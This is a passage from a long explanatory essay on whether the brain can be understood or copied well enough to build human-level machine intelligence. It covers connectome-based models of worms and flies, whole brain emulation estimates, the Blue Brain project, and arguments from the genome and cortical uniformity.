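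Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Science News that researchers can match functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes. The chip experiment supports his point about methods, but it provides little evidence of how much anyone knows about a real nervous system. The best way to judge that is to look at a very small nervous system.

### The worm with a known wiring diagram

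Biologists published a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The hermaphrodite, the worm's usual form, has 302 neurons, less than a tenth of the number of units in the chip. The first diagram had a major gap in the ventral nerve cord, but researchers have since mapped several worms completely. Kassan and Brooks both cited the worm as a sign of slow progress, and nobody yet has a model that predicts what all its neurons will do.

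Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the worm's wiring predicts its neural activity. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the other neurons in the head. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible, and found a reliable response in 1,310. Many pairs joined directly by synapses showed no response, while some pairs with almost no wired connection showed a strong one.

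Randi and colleagues then compared their measurements with a computer model based on the connectome. The model got something right, because pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. To score its predictions across all pairs they used

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the measured response of a pair, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted response and $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1. Someone who ignored the wiring and guessed the average for every pair would score 0, and the model scored below 0.

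One reason is that a connectome does not reliably show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it through other chemicals. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs of the model's connections to the measurements. The predictions improved but were still poor, so something was missing from the wiring diagram itself.

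Chemical signalling outside synapses is part of what was missing. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to any cell with the right receptor. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, the responses matched the wiring better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that appeared to communicate only in this way, which is probably an underestimate. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since provided a draft map of the neuropeptide network. The network is dense, and some of its hubs are little-studied neurons.

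The experiment was limited because the worms were held still, and when free they crawled at less than a fifth of normal speed. Some of the mismatch could also come from the model's assumptions about timing. Signals that travel by diffusion may matter less in a large brain, where they have further to go. Much of the difficulty in understanding the worm comes from a lack of data, and better measurements help. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from the responses they had measured than from its anatomy.

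### Predicting activity

More recent models have had some success by attempting less. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled 15 neurons that help to decide whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Each neuron's activity $x_i$ changes according to

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \beta \sum_j W_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\,\sigma(x_j).$$

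The first term on the right, $f_i$, describes how the neuron would behave alone. The second covers direct electrical contacts, with strengths $W_{ij}$, which pull two neurons towards the same level of activity. The third covers chemical synapses, whose weights $A_{ij}$ are positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones. The function $\sigma$ lets a neuron send a signal only when its activity is above its own average. The constant $\beta$ sets the importance of the electrical contacts, and $\tau$ sets the speed of the whole system.

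Morrison and Young used the connectome to determine which synapses exist and how strong the electrical connections are, but they had to estimate the synapses' weights from 22 recordings of worm brains. Their model switches irregularly between forward and backward states, much as real worms do.

But the 15 simulated neurons depend on the recorded activity of 112 others, which Morrison and Young feed into the model. They also chose $\tau$ to make the simulated neurons switch as fast as real ones, so the match in speed is not a prediction. They left out the neurons PVC and DVA, which are closely involved in movement, because the recordings did not include them. They say that a model with every relevant neuron would be impossible to fit with the existing labelled recordings.

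*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) works around the shortage of recordings differently, by treating each neuron's activity as dependent on the worm's behaviour and otherwise independent of the other neurons. Its model predicts the worm's changing posture from recordings that were not used in training. The shortcut is sensible for predicting movement, but it leaves out how the neurons drive one another, which is most of what a theory of the nervous system would explain.

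In larger animals, models have succeeded mostly with particular circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built from the fruit fly's connectome have predicted how neurons respond in circuits for feeding and grooming, and that a simulation of a young zebrafish has predicted activity in a circuit that controls its eyes. Researchers now have the first standard tests of how well models predict future neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models of several species from 0 to 3 on ten features, and none did well on all ten.

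They also say that researchers lack both data and theory. Without a theory of what glial cells, hormones or particular proteins contribute, researchers cannot tell which measurements they are missing. Several settings of a model may also fit the same recordings equally well, so longer recordings may not be enough to choose between them.

### What neuroscientists do understand

Kassan complained in 2006 that neuroscience had no unifying theory. It still has none, but it has good theories of particular things at different levels.

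The best is the theory of how a neuron produces a spike. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the giant nerve fibre of the squid. The main one is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{\mathrm{Na}}m^3h(V-E_{\mathrm{Na}}) - g_{\mathrm{K}}n^4(V-E_{\mathrm{K}}) - g_L(V-E_L).$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and $I$ is the current that the experimenter injects. The last three terms are currents of sodium, potassium and a small leak. In each, $g$ is how easily the current can flow and $E$ is the voltage at which it stops. The quantities $m$, $h$ and $n$ describe how far the sodium and potassium channels are open, and change with the voltage. If the voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further. The sodium channels then shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage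 falls again.

From their measurements of the membrane, Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that a spike should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. Their theory is excellent at Marr's hardware level, and versions of it describe many kinds of neuron, but it does not explain what any spike is for. It is also of limited use for *C. elegans*, whose neurons mostly respond with graded changes in voltage rather than spikes.

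Early vision is partly understood at the level of procedure. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the first visual area of a cat's cortex respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle and in a particular place. A simple model reproduces much of this behavior by adding the light in some parts of a small patch of the image and subtracting the light in others. Edges often mark the boundaries of objects, which is a plausible answer to Marr's question of why a brain would do this. But models based on bars and stripes do less well with natural scenes, and later stages of vision are harder to explain. Neuroscientists can say roughly how the woman on the railway platform detects the brim of her teacher's hat, but they know much less about how she then recognizes him and recalls his name.

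The theory of reward is strongest at the top two levels. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from neurons in monkeys that release the chemical messenger dopamine. The cells fired when a monkey unexpectedly got a drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice didn't come, they fired less at the moment it was due.

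In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this pattern with a quantity from machine learning, the reward-prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The reward at time $t$ is $r_t$, and $V(s_t)$ now stands for the future reward expected in situation $s_t$. The number $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In this example, the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, $\gamma = 1$. Before learning, the monkey expects nothing, so the error when juice arrives is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After learning, the signal raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error at the signal is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$. If the juice then arrives, the error is $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. If it doesn't, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. The cells fire more when the error is positive, at their usual rate when it is zero, and less when it is negative.

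This theory describes what the cells compute, why it is useful (an animal can learn from its mistaken expectations) and a procedure for computing it. Researchers know less about how the surrounding circuits carry out the subtraction. They also disagree about how much of what dopamine does the theory explains, since some dopamine neurons respond to movement and other things besides reward.

### Where the premise holds

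If "understanding the brain" means knowing how its basic parts work, the third premise is already false in important cases, including the spike. If it means knowing all the hardware that matters, the premise is true today even for a worm, because nobody knows all of a worm's synaptic strengths and chemical signals. The premise is also true if "understanding" means having a model that predicts what the whole system will do, which is how Landgrebe and Smith use the word.

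The premise is most secure when "understanding" means knowing the procedures behind human intelligence. Edges and drops of juice are a small part of what a person thinks about, and neuroscientists have no comparable account of how people reason, plan or follow a conversation. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a practical test of understanding, which is whether someone can predict the smallest interventions that would make a circuit behave in some other chosen way. An engineer could pass this test for the 6502. Neuroscientists who implant a false memory come close to passing it for one memory, but nobody could pass it for human reasoning.

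The claim that nobody will soon understand how the brain works has weaker support. The shortage of data on small nervous systems should ease as instruments improve, and the worm atlas of 2023 is an example of how quickly one experiment can add to what researchers know. Theory may take much longer, since even complete data on the chip did not give researchers a theory of how it worked.

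## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

The team that photographed the 6502 chip and traced its wiring made a copy that ran old video games. They had to know what a transistor does, but not how the chip runs *Donkey Kong*. Advocates of whole brain emulation think that people could copy a brain in much the same way, by finding out what its parts do and how they connect, without learning how it thinks. If so, the pessimist's second premise (that nobody can reproduce how the brain works without understanding it) is false for the sort of understanding that neuroscientists most obviously lack.

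### Scan, translate, run

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is from knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. They argue that copying a brain mainly requires the second kind of knowledge: a database of the parts, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. The model should then do whatever the brain does as a whole, whether or not the modeller expects it. Suppose the brain binds the colour, shape and movement of a passing bus into one object by making the cells that respond to them fire in step. If the model's cells and connections were right, its cells would also fire in step, even if the modeller had never heard of this theory.

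The work has three stages. Technicians first slice and image a dead brain, as they would to make a connectome. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then turns the images into a model by correcting distortions, filling in damaged patches, tracing each fibre from slice to slice, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating quantities such as the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every part thousands of times a second.

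The model also needs a simulated body and environment, which are comparatively easy to provide. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would take.

Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that keeps a particular person's memories and skills. Human-level intelligence requires only the first. Like Simon's general model of hurricanes, such an emulation could probably work despite many errors that would ruin a copy of one person.

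The roadmap's heading for this argument is "Little need for whole-system understanding". "Little" is accurate, since Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a copier needs some theory to recognise which data matter and to test the result. The roadmap is eighteen years old, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, has a group that aims to publish a revised version. Developments since then give a better idea of how much theory the copier needs, and where.

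### How fine the copy has to be

The first thing to decide is what to leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. The two coarsest describe the brain as a set of modules or regions, and the finest includes quantum effects. For the eight in between, they estimated what a model of a human brain would demand:

| Level | What the model adds | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
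|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Groups of neurons, by average activity | 50 | $10^{15}$ |
| 4 | Single neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | $10^{6}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | $10^{7}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes | $10^{8}$ | $10^{27}$ |
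| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | $10^{9}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 10 | Every molecule | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{43}$ |

Level 5 shows how the estimates work. The modeller divides the neurons into about $10^{15}$ compartments, each a short piece of cell with the same voltage throughout. Updating one compartment takes about a thousand operations, and the model needs ten thousand updates a second:

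$$10^{15} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{4} = 10^{22}.$$

Sandberg and Bostrom say these figures are rough, and the factors they give for level 4 multiply to $10^{19}$, not $10^{18}$. Even so, moving from level 4 to level 5 hardly changes the storage needed but multiplies the computing by about ten thousand, so it matters a great deal which of the two levels is enough.

The computing power needed for level 4 is no longer far off. The fastest scientific supercomputers passed $10^{18}$ operations per second in 2022. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a Chinese project, the Digital Twin Brain, that has run 86 billion simple spiking neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. They think memory and the links between processors now limit such simulations more than raw speed does.

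But the Digital Twin Brain is not a copy of a brain. Its builders estimated the connections from medical scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a person's brain scans, so the resemblance mostly measures how well the adjustment worked.

Whether level 4 is enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A physicist can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following each atom, because the atoms affect the beam only through their collective behaviour. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep altering large ones, so a model that omits them makes wrong predictions. Details below some level don't matter if brains are like lasers in this respect. But if brains are like turbulence at every scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible, as Sandberg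 and Bostrom acknowledge and Landgrebe and Smith would expect.

The evidence is mixed on how exact a copy must be. Experimenters have swayed an animal's decision about what it felt by stimulating a single neuron, so small events can have large effects. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two *C. elegans* worms of the same age and sex. Both worms still crawl, feed and find their way to food. The differences may explain why individual worms behave slightly differently, but they suggest that behaviour typical of the species doesn't require every synapse to match.

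In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two hoped that a coarser level would be enough, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll is weak evidence, but there is little better. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question.

Modellers first need some understanding of the brain when they decide which details to leave out. At level 10, a modeller needs little beyond the mechanics of molecules, which physicists know well, and could copy the brain while knowing almost nothing about what it does. But no computer will run that model. Anyone who wants a model that does run has to leave out most of the detail, and has to know which details are safe to lose. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing this by modelling the same small piece of tissue at several levels and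 seeing where the coarser versions start to behave differently. This would require much less than a theory of thought, since modellers would learn which details matter without learning why.

### One cubic millimetre

Scanning is the part of the plan that has gone best. Zanichelli and colleagues compare five animals, and by September 2025 the position was roughly this:

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Mapped synapse by synapse | A leading model |
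|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half | Complete, about ten times over | 136 neurons, with a body that crawls |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Single cells in the top third of the brain | Complete, in both sexes | 127,400 neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 80%, once a second | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | 3,000 neurons that control the eyes |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | 52,000 detailed neurons in visual cortex |
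| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | 1 mm³, or 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simple neurons, connections estimated |

A little arithmetic shows how far there is to go. Imagine a microscope that records one byte for every block of tissue measuring 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres. Such a block has a volume of 640 cubic nanometres, and a cubic millimetre contains $10^{18}$ cubic nanometres, so

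$$\frac{10^{18}}{640} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 1.6 petabytes. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would then produce about 1.9 zettabytes ($1.9 \times 10^{21}$ bytes), enough to fill 95 million hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Zanichelli and colleagues arrive at 2 to 2.8 zettabytes by assuming slightly larger blocks and two bytes for each.

The largest piece of human brain mapped in this way is a sliver of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. It measures a little over a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of images, close to the calculated amount.

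Storage is probably not the worst of the problems, even though the images take up so much space. A compression program has already shrunk such images by up to 128 times while still allowing neurons to be traced, which would reduce 1.9 zettabytes to about 15 exabytes. The images can also be deleted once software has traced the cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a level 4 model of the entire human brain would take 8,000 terabytes, less than six times the size of the images from that one sliver.

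The microscopes are a bigger obstacle. At present speeds, imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a facility the size of a modern chip factory.

Experts then have to check the tracing, because the software sometimes joins two neurons that don't belong together or loses a fibre halfway. It found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in the human sample, but the original release included only 104 corrected cells. Correcting one neuron took an expert more than three and a half hours. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

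Mapping the connections between neurons is becoming cheaper and more accurate. The original worm connectome took fifteen years and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on the zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Even at $100, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The newest tracing software makes at most a tenth as many errors as its predecessors. In mice, the research organisation E11 Bio has made each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, which serves as a barcode. If a fibre vanishes into a damaged patch, the software can look for the same barcode on the other side. In a first demonstration, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

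Such improvements have reduced the work needed to map a fruit fly's brain. Researchers estimated that correcting the map of about half of one fly's central brain, published in 2020, took between 50 and 100 person-years. Four years later the FlyWire project published a map of an entire brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of such work. In the mouse, the MICrONS consortium has mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of the long output fibres. The next target is ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

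Mapping a brain requires money, microscopes and better software, but not a theory of how brains work. Dead tissue can be stored while people build the tools. If the second premise were only about maps, the existing map of the fly's brain would be enough to disprove it.

### From a picture to a strength

As work on the worm showed, a map of connections does not give the strength of each connection or whether it excites or inhibits. An electron microscope shows a synapse's position and size, but very little about the transmitter it releases, the receptors on the other side or the ion channels in the membrane. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom named whether researchers could infer a synapse's behaviour from its image as one of the main uncertainties in the plan. Scanning would be far simpler if they could; otherwise they would need a new scanning method.

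The transmitter glutamate mostly excites the receiving cell in a mammal's brain, but modellers treat it as inhibitory in the fly's brain because the receptors are different. Someone with a perfect map that labelled every glutamate synapse still couldn't tell whether those synapses excite or inhibit the receiving cell without knowing about the receptors.

Researchers therefore want to label the molecules as well as map the fibres. One technique is to soak the tissue in a gel and swell it, in some versions to more than ten times its original width, so that an ordinary light microscope can show single synapses and coloured tags for particular proteins. By staining repeatedly, a team has tagged more than twenty proteins in one piece of mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a study to find out how many tags are enough. Researchers would measure how a set of synapses behave in the living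 animal, then map the receptors in the same cells and look for the smallest set of markers that predicts the behaviour.

If the study worked, it would produce a table for converting images of synapses into synaptic strengths. This would be knowledge about the brain, but of the same kind as knowing what a transistor does. A person could use the table to build a model of the cortex without understanding how people make plans.

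### Watching a living brain

To fill in the table, researchers have to compare maps with recordings, and recording has progressed much less than mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method yet records more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once while distinguishing individual spikes. Nobody has reached 90% even with recordings too coarse to distinguish spikes.

The blur comes from calcium imaging, the technique used to make the worm atlas. A protein glows when calcium enters an active neuron, but the glow fades slowly. A microscope scanning a whole brain may also return to each neuron only once a second, and the neuron may fire dozens of times in between. Newer proteins respond to voltage directly. One team used them to record roughly a quarter to a third of a zebrafish larva's neurons two hundred times a second, but it has so far published data from only one fish.

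Neurons are hard to record in each animal for different reasons. The worm's whole body bends as it moves, so its neurons are hard to track. Air-filled tubes run through the fly's brain and scatter the light. In the mouse, light gets no deeper than about a millimetre and a half, so microscopes can follow a million neurons near the surface but none in the middle. The options are worse for humans. Researchers won't breed people with glowing neurons, so they rely on patients who are already having brain surgery. In one series of eight operations, a fine probe recorded up to 100 neurons at a time, for ten or twenty minutes.

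Neural recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, measured by how many neurons an instrument records and how often it samples them. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible, because no method both covers the whole brain and resolves single cells.

The limits of today's instruments may not be permanent, but anyone who copies a human brain in the coming decades will probably have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure, using rules learned from animals in which researchers can measure both. The best large example to date is the MICrONS mouse. The consortium recorded tens of thousands of neurons in the living animal before mapping a cubic millimetre of its cortex.

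Recordings of neural activity are no substitute for a map of the brain. One group trained artificial neural networks on the recorded activity of 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for about twenty seconds. The group's results imply that predicting nine times as far ahead would take about thirty times as much data, or some 8,400 worms.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

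The nearest thing to a copied brain is a model of the fruit fly that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the 2025 report, which is the source of this account.) They took more than 127,000 neurons and their connections from the FlyWire map. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually leaks the total away, and fires if the total gets high enough. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

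$$w_{ij} = W s_j n_{ij},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between them on the map, $s_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether neuron $j$'s transmitter excites or inhibits, and $W$ is a single number for the whole brain.

The only free parameter was $W$, which Shiu and colleagues set so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire a hundred times a second, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then switched groups of neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were right. The model also predicted that a little-known group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and tests on real flies supported this.

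This is a problem for the second premise. Nobody programmed the model with a procedure for feeding, but synapse counts were apparently enough to reproduce a good part of one. The taste neuron result is especially strong evidence because the modellers learned it from the copy.

The model is still far from a working fly. Its neurons stay silent unless stimulated, whereas those in a real brain are active all the time. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet run a whole fly brain with every neuron at its natural resting activity. The model also has no body, no electrical contacts between cells, and none of the slow chemical signals that make a hungry fly behave differently from a full one. The tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which involve short paths from a sense organ to a muscle. Synapse counts would probably do less well at predicting behavior such as courtship, which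 depends on memory and mood.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system using the wiring of about 45,000 neurons, but they didn't know the strengths of the connections. They guessed that the circuit's purpose is to detect motion, so they showed the model clips from an animated film and adjusted the unknown strengths until it judged movement well. Cells in the model came to prefer particular directions, as the corresponding cells do in real flies. When the team scrambled the wiring or the signs of the connections, the model got worse. The model therefore depended on the wiring map, but the modellers also needed to know what the circuit was for, which is understanding at the top of Marr's three levels. The method worked because everyone agrees that flies need to see motion, whereas nobody could state the task so precisely for most of the human frontal lobe.

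Elsewhere, modellers mostly choose the unknown strengths to fit recordings. The builders of the crawling worm in the table did this to make its 136 neurons behave realistically. A good fit doesn't guarantee that the strengths are right, since several settings may fit the same recordings. A team at the Allen Institute in Seattle built a model of mouse visual cortex whose firing rates resembled those of real mice, but a later study found that it got the pattern of electrical currents across the cortex wrong. The study's researchers fixed this by changing the strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

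### Finding the fault

Suppose technicians scan the brain of the woman from the railway platform after her death, run the model, and show it a picture of her old teacher, but it doesn't respond. Perhaps the software lost a bundle of fibres, or the table of connection strengths is slightly off. A hormone that everyone thought unimportant may be missing, or the simulated eyes may be sending signals that her visual system can't use. Or she may have recognised him but be unable to control her new mouth, since Sandberg and Bostrom expect new emulations to need time to get used to their bodies.

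To find the fault, an engineer would check the stages in between, which requires knowing what should happen there. In the early visual areas, the technicians can show the model a tilted bar and see whether the cells that Hubel and Wiesel described fire. Further along, where the brain turns a face into a name, nobody knows what should happen. The technicians could compare the model with recordings from the living woman, but at best they would have recordings of a hundred or so of her neurons for twenty minutes.

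Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw that emulations would be hard to check and proposed several tests. Researchers can grow an artificial network in a computer, produce fake slices of it, and see whether their software recovers the original network. They can also train a snail or an insect, scan it, and check whether the emulation retains what the animal learned. These are good tests because they need no theory of memory. They also suggest starting with simple animals, since a method that had passed them in a snail and then in a mouse would deserve some trust in a human. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard way to judge whether an emulation is faithful.

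So the second premise looks wrong as a claim about what copying requires in theory. No law requires a copier to know how brains think, and the fly model is a small piece of evidence that a copy can do things its makers didn't understand beforehand. The copier does have to understand the parts, and in practice probably quite a lot about what groups of them do, because the first copies of anything this complicated will have mistakes. A pessimist can fairly say that this is more understanding than anyone has now, though it is much less than a full account of human reasoning.

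### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, tried to simulate the brain before anyone understood how it worked. He started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with a supercomputer from IBM. In July 2009 he told the TED conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of its two flagship research projects, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years.

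In July 2014, less than a year after the Human Brain Project began, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter calling it too narrow and badly run, and hundreds more later added their names. The following March, mediators largely agreed, and said that talk of simulating a whole brain had raised unrealistic expectations. Markram lost his place in the leadership, and the project turned to brain atlases, databases and shared computing tools. It ended in 2023, after spending about 600 million euros, without having simulated a human brain.

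Blue Brain itself continued to model rat brains. By 2024 its largest published model, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, covered 36 cubic millimetres of cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Fifteen years after the TED talk, the model had about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

The model's neurons are very detailed, with branching fibres and many kinds of ion channel, but their wiring is an educated guess. When the project began, nobody had a map of a suitable piece of cortex, so the team placed sixty types of cell at the densities found in real tissue, let their fibres overlap, put connections wherever two fibres passed close enough, and removed the surplus until the number of synapses looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this reproduces the statistics of a real brain but not the wiring of any actual one. If the real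 cortex follows subtler rules about which neurons connect, the model will miss them. The team also tested the model partly against data on whisker movements, which is odd because the model represents a part of the cortex that doesn't serve the whiskers.

Markram argued that neuroscience produces far more data than anyone can fit together, and that building a model is a way to combine them and see what is missing. This argument has some merit. The model reproduced several laboratory experiments, including the effect of silencing chosen neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues credit the project with methods that later mouse modellers adopted. The Human Brain Project's defenders could also point to its atlases and tools, which other scientists use, but none of these achievements is what Markram promised in Oxford.

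Markram's project did not test whether a brain can be copied without being understood, because his team had no connectome to copy and had to work out a likely one from statistics. Its failure counts heavily against his ten-year promise, and against simulating a brain before anyone has measured it. A model built from a complete map of a fly's brain, with the molecules at each synapse labelled, would be a much fairer test of the second premise.

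## The case that the brain's principles are enough

Markram's team modelled ion channels and branching fibres partly because nobody knew which details were safe to leave out. Optimists think that a builder who wants intelligence, and has no interest in copying a brain, can leave out nearly all of them. Their argument has three steps:

1. The brain shows that a physical system can have human-level intelligence.
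2. The brain's intelligence rests on a limited number of principles.
3. People can find those principles and build them into a machine without reproducing the rest of the brain.

On this view, people can build a machine of human-level intelligence without a full account of the brain. A principle here is a general fact about how brains work that an engineer could apply in another material. For example, each early visual cell responds to a small patch of the scene.

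Few people in this debate dispute the first step, but it shows only that such intelligence is possible. The second step is vague about how many principles there are. Ten would help a builder, but ten thousand would be close to a full account of the brain. The principles also have to be sufficient. If intelligence depends on a few principles plus many details that evolution has tuned, a machine with only the principles won't match human intelligence.

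### A small genome

One reason to believe the second step is that the genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits, so the whole genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Suppose someone lists a brain's wiring by naming the neuron on the receiving end of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) gives a fairly low estimate of 100 trillion synapses, and even then the list needs

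$$10^{14} \times 36 = 3.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

which is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. So the genome must contain rules for growing a brain, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", and experience must do much of the rest.

Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who commented on the chip experiment, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In 2024 he and his colleagues applied it to artificial networks by training a small "genome" network to take the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. In some cases the small network was hundreds of times smaller than the list of connections it replaced, and the large network it generated performed well before it had been trained itself.

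The calculation applies only to large brains, which have to grow from compact rules. A list of the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* takes fewer than 60,000 bits, and the worm's genome could hold that list more than three thousand times over.

The genome is compact only in comparison with the brain. Printed out, 775 megabytes of text would fill about 250,000 pages, though much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Its rules may also be the wrong kind, because an engineer can't learn what a finished circuit computes from a rule that guides a growing fibre along a chemical trail. And short rules can be very hard to discover, as Turing showed with his little program on the Manchester computer. The genome argument makes it plausible that the brain's design has a short description, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to find it soon.

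### A cortex that looks much the same all over

The other main support for the second step is a 1978 proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that every region of the cortex performs the same basic operation. Regions that deal with sight, touch and language all have a similar layered structure, and he suggested that they do different jobs mainly because they receive different signals. If he was right, a builder who understood one small piece of cortex would know the basic operation behind most human thought.

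Experiments on ferrets gave this idea some support. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected the nerve fibres from one eye of newborn ferrets towards the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The hearing cortex developed cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets responded as if they saw light that reached only this rewired pathway. So what a region becomes depends heavily on its input. But the rewired cortex was less orderly than normal visual cortex, which suggests that the regions differ somewhat from the start.

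Stanford HAI describes the cortex as many similar six-layered columns, which researchers think carry out variations on one computation, but it also stresses that the brain as a whole is highly modular. The hippocampus handles memories of events and helps with navigation, the basal ganglia help to select actions, and the cerebellum makes skilled movements automatic. A theory of the cortical column would leave out all three of these structures, and the cerebellum alone has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, compared with some 16 billion in the cortex.

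Similar anatomy may also hide different computations, as in the 6502 chip, where a single type of transistor does every job. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in 2014 that the cortex probably uses a varied set of basic operations. Their companion paper, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), lists existing models that partly follow this approach. One treats the visual cortex as a hierarchy of feature detectors and the frontal cortex as a working memory. The phrase "variations on one computation" is compatible with either view until someone specifies how large the variations are.

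### Hawkins's thousand brains

Jeff Hawkins, whose plans Kassan criticised in 2006, has built his career on Mountcastle's idea. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he proposes that each of roughly 150,000 cortical columns learns models of whole objects. Suppose a woman reaches into a cupboard and one fingertip touches a curved rim. A column that receives signals from that finger stores what the finger feels together with its location on the object. As the finger moves, the column updates the location and predicts what she will feel next. The rim could belong to a cup, a bowl or a jar, but another finger, which sends signals to other columns, has found a handle. The columns "vote" by exchanging their lists of candidates, and the cup is the only object on all of them.

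The theory requires every column to track locations, and Hawkins thinks columns do this with something like grid cells, which are neurons that track an animal's position as it moves. Researchers have found signs of grid-like activity in several regions of the human cortex, but nobody has shown that every column has it.

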